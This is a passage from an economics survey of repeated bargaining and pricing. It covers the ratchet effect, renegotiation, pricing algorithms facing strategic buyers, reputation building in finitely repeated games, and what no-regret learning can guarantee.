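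If the seller could commit to a price of 10 in both rounds, she would expect to earn 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5. A high-value buyer would accept at once, since refusing would not bring the price down. Devanur and colleagues prove, extending a result of Baron and Besanko, that a seller who cannot commit never earns more than one who can. Here the freedom to use what she learns lowers her expected earnings by 0.9. It benefits the buyer and raises the total surplus from 9.5 to 11.3, because a low-value buyer buys in the second round.

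### A third round

If they meet three times, a high-value buyer who passes for a low-value one in the first round gains 6 in each of the next two, which is worth 6 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 10.26. This is more than his value of 10 for the first item. To get him to reveal his high value, the seller would have to set a first price of 10 − 10.26 = −0.26, so she would be paying him to take the item.

A low-value buyer would accept them too, gaining 4.26 in the first round and then refusing to buy at 10 in later rounds. Any first price of 4 or less attracts both types, and any price above 4 is too high to get a high-value buyer to reveal his value, so no first price completely separates the two types.

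The discount factor determines how long a relationship can be before this happens. Separation in the first round needs a price above 4. A high-value buyer gains less than 6 by accepting that price, and he compares this with the 6 he could gain in every later round by refusing. With two rounds, the later gain is smaller whatever the discount factor. With three rounds, separation works only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, and if there is no last round, it works only below 0.5. The seller therefore finds it harder to learn anything at the start when the parties care more about the future.

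With three rounds, her best plan is to charge 4 in the first, which teaches her nothing, and then play the two-round game, charging 4.6 and then 10 or 4. This earns 4 + 0.9 × 8.6 = 11.74. Partial separation in the first round would earn at most about 9.41, and committing to charge 10 throughout would earn 13.55.

### Contracts that the parties can renegotiate

Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, analyse this problem under two assumptions about contracts. In one case, the parties can sign only a series of short-term contracts, as the weekly seller and buyer do. The price is then low in all but the last few rounds, as mentioned earlier. Devanur and colleagues note that Schmidt (1993) extended this result from two possible values to any discrete set. The three-round example has the same form, with learning delayed until the end.

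In the other case, the parties can sign a long-term contract but cannot commit not to renegotiate it. Suppose the weekly seller offers one contract for all three rounds, worth 27.1 to a high-value buyer and 10.84 to a low-value buyer. If the buyer refuses, she will conclude that his value is 4 and offer the remaining two rounds at 4 each. A high-value buyer would gain 10.26 by refusing, so he is willing to pay up to 16.84 for the contract. A low-value buyer refuses that price and buys the last two rounds instead. The seller expects 11.84, slightly more than with short-term contracts. She can again separate the two types of buyer because neither can take a cheap first item and leave.

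She would like to ask for the full 27.1 and threaten never to sell again if the buyer refuses. But after a refusal both of them would gain from a deal at 4, so they would agree to drop the threat. Someone selling a durable good, such as a machine that the buyer needs only once, has the same difficulty, because buyers may wait for her to cut the price. Coase argued that this brings the price down almost at once if buyers lose little by waiting. Hart and Tirole find that the best renegotiable contract is closely related to the outcome for such a seller.

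Renegotiation undermines a promise not to cut the price because both sides may want the cut, but a buyer would never agree to drop a promise not to raise it. Devanur and colleagues study a seller who promises never to raise the price after a purchase. In the three-round example, a high-value buyer would then reveal himself at any first price up to about 6.21, and the seller would again expect to earn 11.84. The gain is much larger when the buyer's value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the relationship is long. Over 100 days, a seller with full commitment earns 25 on average, and one who can promise only not to raise the price earns about 7. Without any commitment, the seller's total revenue stays below a fixed amount no matter how many days there are.

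### A regulator and many possible types

Separation was possible in the two-round example because the gap between 10 and 4 is wide. Laffont and Tirole show what happens when there is no gap. In their model, a regulator deals with the same firm in two periods. The firm's cost equals an inherent level, which only the firm knows, minus its manager's effort to reduce it. The regulator observes the cost but not the effort, reimburses the cost, and adds a payment that can depend on that cost. The inherent level can be anywhere in an interval and is the same in both periods. In the first period, the regulator cannot commit to a payment scheme for the second; a government, for instance, cannot bind its successor.

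They prove that no first-period scheme makes every type of firm choose a different cost. If one did, the regulator would know the firm's type by the second period and leave it no profit. Suppose the firm instead imitates a slightly less efficient one. Its first-period loss is tiny, because it was already choosing its best option and small departures from a best option reduce profit very little. Its second-period gain is larger, because it can meet the easier target with less effort. For example, if exaggerating its inefficiency by x loses the firm x² in the first period and gains it 0.9x in the second, exaggerating by 0.1 loses 0.01 and gains 0.09, and exaggerating by 0.01 loses 0.0001 and gains 0.009.

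The regulator cannot solve this by paying more to firms that show low costs, because no scheme can deter firms from both slightly overstating and slightly understating their inherent costs. Let *g* be the change in a firm's first-period payoff for each unit by which it overstates its inherent cost. A small overstatement saves the firm the same amount of effort in the second period, worth 0.9 per unit today, so deterring it requires *g* to be −0.9 or less. But a firm could instead pretend to be slightly more efficient than it is, collect the higher payment and quit before the second period. Deterring that requires *g* to be at least zero.

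Firms can still sort themselves into groups, with every firm in a group choosing the same cost. If the manager's disutility from effort *e* is *e*²/2 and the discount factor is 0.9, the groups' costs in such an equilibrium must be at least 0.9 apart. When the regulator is already fairly sure of the firm's type, the best scheme either gives almost all firms one cost target or is extremely complicated and still leads very different types to choose the same cost. Under a single target, the least efficient firms work harder than they would if the regulator knew their type, and the most efficient firms work less hard.

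Full separation remains possible with finitely many types, but as the number of types grows, the required costs become so extreme that no regulator would want them. A regulator with full commitment would offer the same scheme twice and ignore what the first period revealed. Researchers can also test the ratchet effect on people in a laboratory, where they can add or remove commitment.

### When the buyer's value can change

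A seller has to keep testing a buyer whose valuation of the good can change. In Kennan's bargaining cycles, a refused demand makes the seller pessimistic about that valuation, so she next asks for low prices that the buyer is sure to accept. After several of these offers, she becomes optimistic enough to demand a high price again. Kennan's working paper applies the model mainly to labour contracts, where the union is the seller and only the employer knows what the labour is worth.

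The soft price falls further below the buyer's lowest value as the cycle goes on, because a buyer whose value is currently low can restart the cycle by refusing. Suppose the weekly buyer's value again has a 5 per cent chance of switching, and the seller is due to demand 10 next week. If he refuses 4 now, which a high-value buyer would have accepted, he convinces her that his value is low, and she makes another soft offer next week instead. There is a 5 per cent chance that his value will then be 10 and that he will gain 6, so on that week alone the refusal is worth 0.05 × 6 × 0.9 = 0.27. To keep him buying, she has to charge no more than 3.73. Earlier in the cycle, a smaller reduction is enough because the tough demand is further away.

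Refusals can therefore reveal information as well as hide it. Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, study both motives in a two-period model where the buyer's value is drawn afresh each period and only he knows how likely it is to be high. Suppose the seller asks 7, and will ask 10 next time if he buys and 4 if he refuses. A buyer who values the item at 10 today gives up 3 by refusing and, without discounting, gains 6 later if his value is high again, so he should refuse if the chance of a high value next time is more than one half. Among buyers who value the item at 10 today, those who refuse are therefore more likely to value it highly again than those who accept.

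A seller who faced a new customer each time would sometimes charge a high price just to learn about demand. A seller who faces a strategic repeat buyer often does best to set a price that reveals nothing about the buyer's value. In the equilibrium that is best for her, she never sets an informative first price. In the equilibrium that is worst for her, she may even charge less than the buyer's lowest possible value, to keep low-value buyers from refusing in order to signal that their value is low.

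### Noisy records of past trades

So far the seller has remembered every purchase correctly. In Dilmé's model, the buyer's value is permanent, but each new seller sees only a noisy record of his purchases. Prices depend on how noisy that record is. If it were pure noise, every seller would charge the best price for a single sale, which is 10 with the weekly buyer's values. If it were almost perfect, the price would approach 4, because a high-value buyer would have so much to lose by accepting a higher price.

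In intermediate cases, sellers learn more slowly partly because every buyer accepts the low price. When the record is precise enough, learning also slows because a high-value buyer refuses some high prices, which makes a record of refusals weaker evidence of a low value. More accurate records therefore make buyers' behaviour less informative.

Unexpectedly, the buyer therefore tends to benefit from a more accurate record of his purchases. A privacy regulator who made an already imprecise record noisier would raise prices and reduce trade. Showing sellers the earlier prices as well as the purchases helps the buyer when the purchase record is imprecise, but it can hurt him when the record is accurate, because he then refuses more often. These results assume that he knows what the sellers can see and acts on it. A buyer who did not realise that anyone was keeping records would pay more as the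 records became more accurate.

### Algorithms that learn a price

In the models above, the seller starts with a correct probability for each type of buyer. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who starts without these probabilities. Its example is an online exchange for advertising space, where the same advertiser may want thousands of slots a day and is often the only bidder. The seller announces in advance an algorithm that sets each price from the earlier prices and the buyer's answers, and the buyer chooses the best strategy against it. So unlike Hart and Tirole's seller, she can commit to how she will use what she learns.

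Computer scientists usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what the best single fixed action would have earned against the same responses. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round falls towards zero. This is a poor standard for a seller. Suppose a buyer who values each slot at 10 refuses every price above 1. A no-regret algorithm will learn to charge about 1, and in hindsight that was indeed the best price, because he refused all the others. It has no regret and loses 9 a round. (The roles can be reversed, with a seller exploiting a buyer who follows a no-regret algorithm.)

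Amin and colleagues therefore define strategic regret as what the seller would have earned from an honest buyer at the best fixed price, minus her actual revenue. If the buyer's value is always *v*, this is *v* times the number of rounds *T*, minus her revenue. Values and prices lie between 0 and 1.

The simplest way to look for *v* is a binary search, which tries 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. But a single false refusal at the start keeps the price below 1/2 permanently. Amin and colleagues' Monotone algorithm instead starts at a price of 1, lowers it by a small percentage after each refusal, and leaves it unchanged after a purchase, so the buyer has to give up many purchases to lower the price noticeably. For a million rounds, each cut is about 0.1 per cent. If the buyer's discount factor is 0.9 and his value is 1, their bound limits the seller's loss to about 40,000 of a possible million.

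When the buyer's value is redrawn each round, another algorithm tests every price for a while and then charges the one that earned most. The tests must last longer than accurate estimation requires, so that a buyer who wants to distort the results has to give up more good purchases.

### Why the buyer has to be less patient than the seller

These guarantees depend on the buyer's horizon, which is the sum of his discount factors over all rounds and never exceeds 10 at a per-round discount factor of 0.9. The seller counts revenue in all *T* rounds equally. She can therefore make the buyer lose more by deceiving her than he could gain from all future rounds, after discounting, and still have almost all the rounds left to profit from knowing his value.

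Amin and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is some buyer against whom its strategic regret is at least one twelfth of his horizon. Their proof turns the repeated sale into a single one. Suppose an algorithm got nearly the full value from every buyer. The seller could then ask a buyer for his value once, simulate how someone with that value would play against the algorithm, pick one simulated round at random, weighting the rounds as the buyer does, and carry out its result. The buyer would have no reason to lie to her, just as he would have no reason to lie to the mediator in the revelation principle. This single sale would also get nearly the full value from every buyer, which is impossible because a high-value buyer could always claim a lower value.

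If the buyer does not discount, his horizon is *T*, and the seller's loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. She may still learn his value. For example, if she picks prices at random, he has no reason to lie, and his answers soon reveal it. But she cannot profit from knowing it, because he will change his answers once her prices depend on them. She also cannot profit from learning his value when both parties discount equally. Zuo (2026), in *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, points to the known result that the seller's best scheme is then to charge the best single-sale price in every round.

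Assuming an impatient buyer is reasonable in advertising, where a slot bought long after a film has opened is worth almost nothing. But it is hard to see why an employer would be much less patient than a union, or a shop than its wholesaler. The assumption is also stronger than it looks. Zuo notes, following Börgers, that a patient seller could make unlimited profits just by lending to an impatient buyer. At a discount factor of 0.9, the buyer would promise to repay nearly 34,000 in round 100 for a loan of 1 in round 1. Zuo excludes such loans by allowing the buyer to leave at any time.

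### Making a false refusal expensive

Later algorithms reduce the seller's loss by making false refusals more costly to the buyer. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) shows that any algorithm that only lowers its price until the first purchase and then keeps it can lose at least on the order of the square root of *T*, even against an honest buyer. The paper's alternative searches quickly but repeats each refused price for several rounds before going lower. If it repeats the price 50 times and the buyer's discount factor is 0.9, the delay reduces the gains from a lower price to about half a per cent of their value. The buyer then has no reason to refuse a price more than about 0.05 below his own value.

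An honest refusal now also wastes 50 rounds, so the search must involve few refusals. It raises the price in large steps until the buyer refuses, then in much smaller steps within the last interval, and needs at most six refused prices in a million rounds. With the best number of repetitions, about 115, the bound on the seller's loss is roughly 750, compared with 40,000 for Monotone. To choose that number, the seller must know the number of rounds and an upper limit on the buyer's discount factor.

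Drutsa (2017), in *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions*, removes the need to know the number of rounds, *T*. Under mild conditions on how the buyer discounts, his algorithm's loss grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of *T*, a term that less than doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. The algorithm never lowers its price, so a refusal can at most prevent an increase. No algorithm that names a single price each round can make the loss grow more slowly, because the seller loses sales while she searches for the right price, even when the buyer refuses honestly.

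Zuo gets around this limit in a preprint by offering a menu of two options. Suppose the seller has narrowed the buyer's value down to between 0.6 and 0.8. She offers the item for certain at 0.62, or an 80 per cent chance of it for 0.48. A buyer with a value of 0.75 gains 0.13 from the certain item and 0.12 from the gamble, so he takes the certain item. One with a value of 0.65 gains 0.03 and 0.04, so he takes the gamble. His choice tells her which half of the range he is in, and she earns money either way, whereas a refusal would have earned her nothing. (For goods that can be divided, the gamble can be 80 per cent of the quantity.)

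The seller repeats the same menu for many rounds and never sells to the buyer again if he switches options during those rounds. This limits her total loss to a constant multiple of the buyer's horizon, however long the relationship lasts. Zuo proves that no menu algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. He also proves that, in this setting, menu algorithms earn exactly as much as the best scheme in which the seller asks the buyer for his value at the outset and commits to a full schedule of prices.

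The scheme depends on the seller's binding commitment to stop dealing with a buyer who switches options. By the time he switches, she may know his value almost exactly, and by refusing to deal with him she loses a sale in every remaining round. Without the commitment, she would be tempted to start selling to him again immediately, and a buyer who expected that could switch whenever it suited him.

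## Building a reputation and later abandoning it

The buyers in the last section tried to keep sellers from learning about them, but a buyer may want a seller to learn his pattern if knowing it makes her give way. For example, he may want to be known for refusing any price above 5, but the seller knows that he is tempted to pay more. In the early 1980s David Kreps, Robert Wilson, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that his threat to refuse can work if she has even a small doubt that he is tempted.

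### Imitating a stubborn buyer

Suppose a buyer meets 100 sellers one after another, and everyone knows he values the good at 10. Each sells to him once, has no costs, can ask either 5 or 8, and knows everything that happened before. Assume that he always accepts 5. The last seller asks 8, because the buyer gains 2 by paying and has no later seller to impress. The 99th seller knows that nothing the buyer does now will change the last price, so she asks 8 too, and he pays it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier seller, so the buyer pays 8 every time and gains 200 in all. Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox (1978) has the same structure, with a monopolist who cannot scare off a finite series of competitors by starting price wars.

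Now suppose the sellers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the buyer is a commitment type, a player who always follows one fixed rule, in this case never to pay 8. A seller prefers to ask 5 if she thinks he is more than 37.5 per cent likely to refuse 8. In equilibrium, the first 96 sellers ask 5. They know that even an ordinary buyer would probably refuse 8, because paying it would reveal that he is ordinary and lose him the low price from then on. The 97th seller asks 8, and he pays it with a probability of about 81 per cent. An ordinary buyer who imitates the commitment type until then expects to gain 488 instead of 200.

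The sellers learn nothing from the first 96 deals because both kinds of buyer act the same way. The 97th seller changes her price only because she knows how few sellers remain.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) apply the same idea to two parties who meet repeatedly. Suppose Alice and Bob each get 1 in a round when both cooperate and 0 when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other loses 1. Alice thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Bob can only play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies her last move. In every equilibrium of the kind they study, an ordinary Bob imitates tit-for-tat as long as more than 72 rounds remain, whether the game has 100 rounds or 10,000. If he defects while Alice cooperates, he gains at most 1.5 and reveals that he is ordinary, and both then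 defect until the end. His possible gain from continuing the imitation grows with the number of rounds left. Kreps and colleagues add that their bounds are loose, so cooperation may last longer.

Alice and Bob can cooperate even if she is not fooled. In one variant, she knows that Bob is ordinary, but he is not sure that she knows. He keeps imitating tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she pretends to be deceived because she benefits from cooperation too.

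### How often a stubborn type can surprise

The example with 100 sellers allows for only two kinds of buyer. Fudenberg and Levine (1989) proved a result that holds whatever other kinds the sellers consider possible. *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* (Schmidt, 1992) restates their argument, which applies to this example.

Suppose the buyer refuses 8 every time. A seller asks 8 only if she thinks a refusal is at most 37.5 per cent likely. By Bayes' rule, each such refusal multiplies the probability that he is stubborn by at least 1/0.375, or about 2.67. From 1 per cent it rises to at least 2.7, then 7.1, 19 and 51 per cent. After four refusals, therefore, no seller will ask 8 again. In general, if the commitment type has an initial probability of μ, opponents who keep seeing its action can think that action less than π likely in at most

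ln μ / ln π

rounds. In this example the formula gives 4.7, so the limit is four.

The buyer loses at most four purchases however many sellers there are, which hardly matters to him if he is patient. The sellers must eventually stop believing that he will probably pay, even if they still suspect that he is only pretending to be stubborn.

### Why a patient seller is harder to impress

Four refusals are enough because each seller cares only about her own sale. A single seller who deals with him every week has more to gain from testing him. Suppose her discount factor is 0.9 and that, once he has paid 8, he will pay it every week. A successful test gains her 3 a week, a discounted total of 30, while a failed one loses her a sale at 5. Testing is better than settling for 5 if the chance that he will pay 8 is greater than one in seven.

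She may therefore test him when she thinks a refusal is 86 per cent likely. Because she expected the refusal, it may multiply her estimate of the probability that he is stubborn by only 7/6. The formula now allows 29 refusals instead of four, and at a discount factor of 0.99 it allows 278. She might even put up with several refusals she knows are coming if she expects him to give in soon afterwards.

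The buyer's own patience matters too. Suppose all 29 refusals came first and he then paid 5 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, his discounted average gain would be 0.24 a week, less than the 2 he would get by paying 8 from the start. With a discount factor of 0.99, his gain would be 3.74.

Schmidt shows that a patient opponent's tests are still limited in games of conflicting interests. In these games, one party's preferred commitment strategy leaves her opponent with no more than he could secure if she were trying to hurt him, so he risks nothing by giving way to it. If he resists, he must expect to recover his losses within a limited number of rounds, because he discounts the future. He must therefore think she is reasonably likely to give in during at least one of those rounds, and Fudenberg and Levine's argument limits how often he can be wrong about that. If there is any chance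 that she is the commitment type, and she is patient enough compared with him, she gets nearly her commitment payoff in every equilibrium, whatever other types are possible.

The condition is necessary as well as sufficient, apart from trivial cases. In Schmidt's counterexample, both parties do best by coordinating, and the first gets 10 in each round when they do. The second expects her to coordinate but refuses to do so himself in every twentieth round, so she averages only 9.5. He fears she may be a third type, who is indifferent to the outcome and would stop coordinating for good if he broke this cycle. She cannot show him that she isn't, because all her possible types act the same way as long as he keeps to the cycle.

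Bargaining does not quite fit the condition, since a trade needs some cooperation. The weekly example satisfies it only because of the assumption that the buyer always accepts 5. Otherwise he could hurt the seller more by buying nothing. In another of Schmidt's examples, the buyer and the seller each name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The buyer would like to be known for always bidding the smallest positive amount, which would get him almost the whole surplus. If he could bid zero, the seller would gain nothing from the trade and might as well block it.

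### A seller who may have high costs

In Schmidt's *Commitment through Incomplete Information in a Simple Repeated Bargaining Game* (1993), the sellers whom others imitate are perfectly rational. Sellers' costs are private, and those with the highest costs refuse low prices because they would lose money by accepting.

Reversing the roles in the weekly example shows how this works. The buyer, who values the good at 10, now names the price in each round. The seller's cost is 0 or 6 with equal probability, and only she knows it. If a low-cost seller accepts a price below 6, she reveals that her cost is 0, and the buyer offers her 0 from then on. Like the high-value buyer earlier, she therefore refuses any such price if her discount factor is above 1/2 and enough rounds remain.

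In a relationship of 20 rounds with a discount factor of 0.9, the buyer pays 6 in each of the first 18 rounds, while a low-cost seller imitates a high-cost one. In round 19 he offers 5.4. If she accepts, he offers 0 in round 20, and if she refuses, he offers 6. A low-cost seller accepts, because 6 in round 20 is worth only 5.4 to her in round 19.

Schmidt proves that, with any number of possible costs, the seller can credibly refuse every price below the highest possible cost until the end of the game. The result requires a finite number of rounds and a seller's discount factor above 0.5. It covers only equilibria with a "weak Markov property", which roughly means that the past matters through the buyer's current beliefs about costs. In an earlier version, *Commitment through Incomplete Information in a Simple Repeated Bargaining Model* (1990), Schmidt claimed that neither party's discount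 factor mattered.

Unlike in games of conflicting interests, the seller does not have to be more patient than the buyer. This result is stronger but covers a narrower set of seller types, because Schmidt allows uncertainty only about the seller's costs. The theorem does not apply if the buyer also suspects that the seller is confused, spiteful or bound by a company rule.

### When both parties may be stubborn

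If both parties can build reputations, each may wait for the other to concede first. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, study two parties who divide a surplus of 1 and make demands that add up to more than 1. A stubborn party never accepts less than its demand, while an ordinary party can hold out for a while and then concede, taking what remains after the other's demand.

Suppose the seller demands 0.6 and the buyer 0.7, both discount the future at a rate of 0.1 a week, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn. The buyer would get 0.4 by conceding, so each week of waiting costs him about 0.04. If the seller conceded first, he would gain an extra 0.3. He is therefore indifferent between waiting and conceding if she concedes at a rate of 0.04/0.3, or about 0.133 a week. By the same reasoning, she is indifferent if he concedes at a rate of 0.03/0.3, or 0.1 a week.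 When both parties have the same discount rate *r*, each concedes at the rate

*r*(1 − own demand)/(sum of demands − 1).

If their discount rates differ, *r* is the counterpart's rate, since the counterpart is the one who has to be indifferent.

As the weeks pass without a concession, each party looks more stubborn. At these rates, the buyer would become certain that the seller was stubborn after 34.5 weeks, and the seller would become certain about the buyer after 46.1 weeks. But both have to become certain at the same moment. An ordinary buyer who became certain first would concede immediately. An ordinary seller who foresaw this would not concede just before that moment, so she would not be conceding at the required rate.

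The buyer's reputation therefore has to rise at the start, so he concedes immediately with a probability of 1 − 0.01^(1/4), or about 0.684. If he does not concede, the probability that he is stubborn jumps to 3.2 per cent, then reaches 100 per cent after 34.5 weeks, at the same time as the seller's. An ordinary seller can expect about 0.505 and an ordinary buyer 0.4. They lose the remaining 0.095 through delay.

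The buyer does worse because he asked for more. A greedy demand leaves the counterpart little to lose by waiting, so the greedy party can concede only slowly, and its reputation grows slowly too. To avoid having to concede first, the buyer would need either an initial chance of at least 3.2 per cent of being stubborn or a discount rate of no more than 0.075. Making stubbornness rarer on both sides does not help him, because reputations then take longer to build and his, which grows more slowly, falls further behind hers. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of being stubborn, he would concede immediately with a probability of 0.97.

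When there are many possible stubborn types, an ordinary party also has to choose which one to imitate. As stubbornness becomes rare, parties with a wide choice of demands get shares inversely proportional to their discount rates. Equally patient parties get half each, and a party with a discount rate of 0.05 gets two-thirds against one with 0.1. Rubinstein's model gives the same shares when the parties alternate offers quickly, but Abreu and Gul's result holds as long as both can make offers frequently, even if they don't alternate.

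In this model, a party that breaks its pattern gives up its reputation completely. If the buyer reduced his demand from 0.7 to 0.65, he would reveal that he was ordinary, while the seller might still be stubborn. She could then get her 0.6 almost immediately by holding out. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) call this absence of haggling "somewhat counterfactual" in *Reputational Bargaining*. In early laboratory experiments, small changes in demands did not lead to immediate agreement.

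### One reputation in two negotiations

A party that negotiates with several counterparts may have to maintain the same reputation with all of them. In *Reputational Spillovers*, Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser (2026) extend Abreu and Gul's model to a central party that bargains with two others at once, with every concession public. The central party is stubborn either in both negotiations or in neither. If it concedes to one counterpart, it reveals that it is not stubborn, so it immediately concedes to the other too.

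Suppose a firm bargains with a large union over a surplus of 3 and with a small union over a surplus of 1. All three demand 60 per cent of the surplus they bargain over and have the same discount rate. The chance of being stubborn is 16 per cent for the large union, 4 per cent for the firm and 1 per cent for the small union. If the two negotiations were separate and private, the firm would concede to the large union at once with a probability of 75 per cent, and the small union would concede to the firm at once with the same probability.

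When concessions are public, the large union initially waits. The firm has more to lose by conceding to the small union, because it would then have to settle both disputes. It is willing to hold out only if the small union concedes at four times the usual rate. A small union that has not conceded therefore quickly starts to look stubborn, and the firm's reputation now needs a head start. The firm immediately concedes to both unions with a probability of 50 per cent, and the small union never concedes immediately. An ordinary firm's expected payoff falls from 1.75 to 1.6, while an ordinary small union's rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The large union also does worse than in separate talks.

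Spillovers change payoffs only if one of the outer parties is initially more likely to be stubborn than everyone else. If the firm has the strongest reputation, each party's expected payoff is the same as in separate negotiations. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser also find that the firm's loss persists when every party's probability of being stubborn becomes very small, with the ratios between them unchanged.

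### Do the results depend on the assumed types?

All of these models need some small probability of an unusual kind of player, and a theorist who can choose which kind may be able to explain anything. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed that if the parties are patient and the game is long, almost any outcome that gives each party more than the minimum it can secure is an equilibrium for some choice of very unlikely type. The result on the prisoner's dilemma also depends on the type chosen. Suppose Alice suspects that Bob enjoys mutual cooperation, instead of suspecting that he can only play tit-for-tat. If both know that Alice has no such taste herself, Kreps and colleagues find that both defect in every round.

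Schmidt replies that a party uncertain about its counterpart should allow for many odd types, not just one. In games of conflicting interests, the commitment type then determines the outcome, whatever other types are possible. Abreu and Gul have a similar defence, since the shares they derive in the limit do not depend on the relative likelihood of different stubborn demands. These are good answers to Fudenberg and Maskin, but Schmidt's applies to few bargaining games, and Abreu and Gul's depends on the stubborn types being simple.

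Abreu and Gul point out that their result can fail, for example, when a stubborn party insists on 0.6 but would accept 0.48. If the counterpart offers 0.48, the stubborn party accepts, but an ordinary party refuses if it can get about half by showing that it is ordinary too. Who makes offers, and when, can then matter again.

Stubborn types whose behaviour changes over time are harder to deal with. Abreu and Pearce, who combine reputation with binding contracts, allow such types but assume that they announce their plans truthfully. Wolitzky (2011) considers a weak type that makes the same announcement as a truly stubborn one and behaves the same way for a long time, but then gives in. If the weak type is more common, the counterpart does best to wait, and the reputation loses its value. The outcome then depends on how common each type is, which a negotiator can hardly know because the two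 types look the same until one gives in.

Other results depend on what happens if the parties disagree. In Compte and Jehiel's (2002) model, each party can leave for an outside option. Suppose the only stubborn types demand 0.7, and each party could get 0.4 elsewhere. A party convinced that its counterpart is stubborn will leave instead of accepting 0.3, so an ordinary party gains nothing by imitating stubbornness. Two equally patient parties then immediately agree on roughly equal shares. Fanning and Wolitzky note that this argument is weaker when there are also moderate stubborn types, whose demands leave the counterpart more than the outside option.

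Private costs can also bring back delay. *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023) models a buyer who does not know whether a seller's cost is high or low. If he offers a price between the two costs, a high-cost seller cannot profitably accept, so she can hold out for the entire surplus. Delay then keeps a low-cost seller from making the same demand. It persists even as stubborn types become vanishingly rare, if the gap between the costs is large and the low cost is likely enough. Pei and Vairo report that Fanning (2023) found no such inefficiency under different assumptions about which stubborn demands and which costs are possible.

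Wolitzky (2012) asks how much a reputation is worth if the parties do not share the expectations that an equilibrium requires. An ordinary counterpart may hold any beliefs, as long as her behaviour is rational given them. A party that has a probability *z* of becoming bound to the demands it announces can still guarantee itself a share of 1/(1 − ln *z*) against her by demanding that share at first and then raising the demand to make up for any delay. The guaranteed share is about 0.18 if *z* is 1 per cent and about 0.13 if *z* is 0.1 per cent. In Abreu and Gul's model, an equally patient party can expect about half when stubbornness is rare, but only if both sides correctly anticipate each other's behaviour.

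## What a learning algorithm can guarantee against a counterpart who knows it

Neither Wolitzky's guarantee for an announced demand nor the theory of learning in games requires the parties to anticipate each other correctly. The theory concerns how well a party can do if it has to learn its counterpart's behaviour from experience.

### Parties who try to predict each other

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study parties who play the same game forever. Each party knows its own payoffs, starts with a belief about the other's strategy, updates that belief by Bayes' rule, and always best responds to it. Kalai and Lehrer prove that the parties' forecasts eventually become almost correct and that their play becomes almost the same as in an equilibrium of the repeated game. The main requirement, called a "grain of truth", is that each party initially gives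 a positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other actually follows.

This theorem holds however often a counterpart changes his behaviour, provided the other party considered his whole plan possible from the start. But the forecasts become correct only for situations that arise. Once the weekly buyer's refusals have brought the price down to 4, the seller correctly predicts that he will buy every week, and she never discovers that he values the good at 10.

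*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that the grain of truth condition is harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies, and Alice wins if the coins match. Each considers a list of rules the other might follow, and for every rule on one list, the rule that always shows the opposite side is on the other. If Alice's own rule is on Bob's list, then her list includes the rule "work out what Alice is about to show, and show the opposite". If she could learn to predict this rule, she would start matching it, but by construction it never matches her. So either Alice cannot learn to predict every rule on her list, or her own rule is missing from Bob's.

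Nachbar proves a general version of this for many repeated games. The result requires the parties to have broad, roughly symmetrical beliefs about each other's strategies and to choose their best responses to those beliefs. Parties with narrower beliefs can avoid the problem, for example if both already expect a particular equilibrium, but then they have hardly learned it from each other.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, assume that neither party knows the other's exact payoffs, but place no such conditions on beliefs. Their example is matching pennies with a small random change to each player's payoffs. A player is then almost never exactly indifferent, so she shows one side for certain. If her opponent can predict which side, he acts on it, and she changes her next move when she sees what he does. They prove that in such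 games rational players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use.

### Regret instead of prediction

A party can also give up on prediction and look for a guarantee that holds whatever the counterpart does. Suppose that in round *t* the counterpart plays *a*ₜ, the learner plays *b*ₜ, and the learner's payoff is *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ). Its regret after *T* rounds, or its shortfall against the best single action, is

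max over *b* of Σ [*u*(*a*ₜ, *b*) − *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ)],

and a no-regret algorithm keeps this sum growing more slowly than *T*.

Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, proves that an algorithm without any randomness cannot do this. A counterpart who knows it can work out its next choice and make that choice earn nothing, while some fixed action earns at least half the maximum. This rules out the simplest method, which is to play whatever would have earned the most so far. (When both players do this it is called fictitious play, a procedure that researchers have also given to language models.)

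The standard remedy is multiplicative weights. The algorithm gives every action a weight, multiplies the weight when the action does well, and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. In Hartline's example, the weight doubles whenever the action earns 1. With *k* actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a well-chosen multiplier, the average regret after *T* rounds is at most 2√(ln *k*/*T*). With three actions, this bound is 0.021 after 10,000 rounds and 0.0021 after a million.

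Multiplicative weights is mean-based, which makes it easy to anticipate. Let *S*ₜ(*b*) be the total that action *b* would have earned up to round *t*. An algorithm is mean-based if, whenever

*S*ₜ(*b*) < *S*ₜ(*b*′) − γ*T*

for some other action *b*′, it plays *b* with a probability of at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as *T* grows. In other words, it nearly always plays an action whose record is close to the best.

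Swap regret is a stricter measure. It asks whether the learner would have done better by replacing each of its actions according to some rule π, such as "whenever I played Right, play Middle instead":

max over π of Σ [*u*(*a*ₜ, π(*b*ₜ)) − *u*(*a*ₜ, *b*ₜ)].

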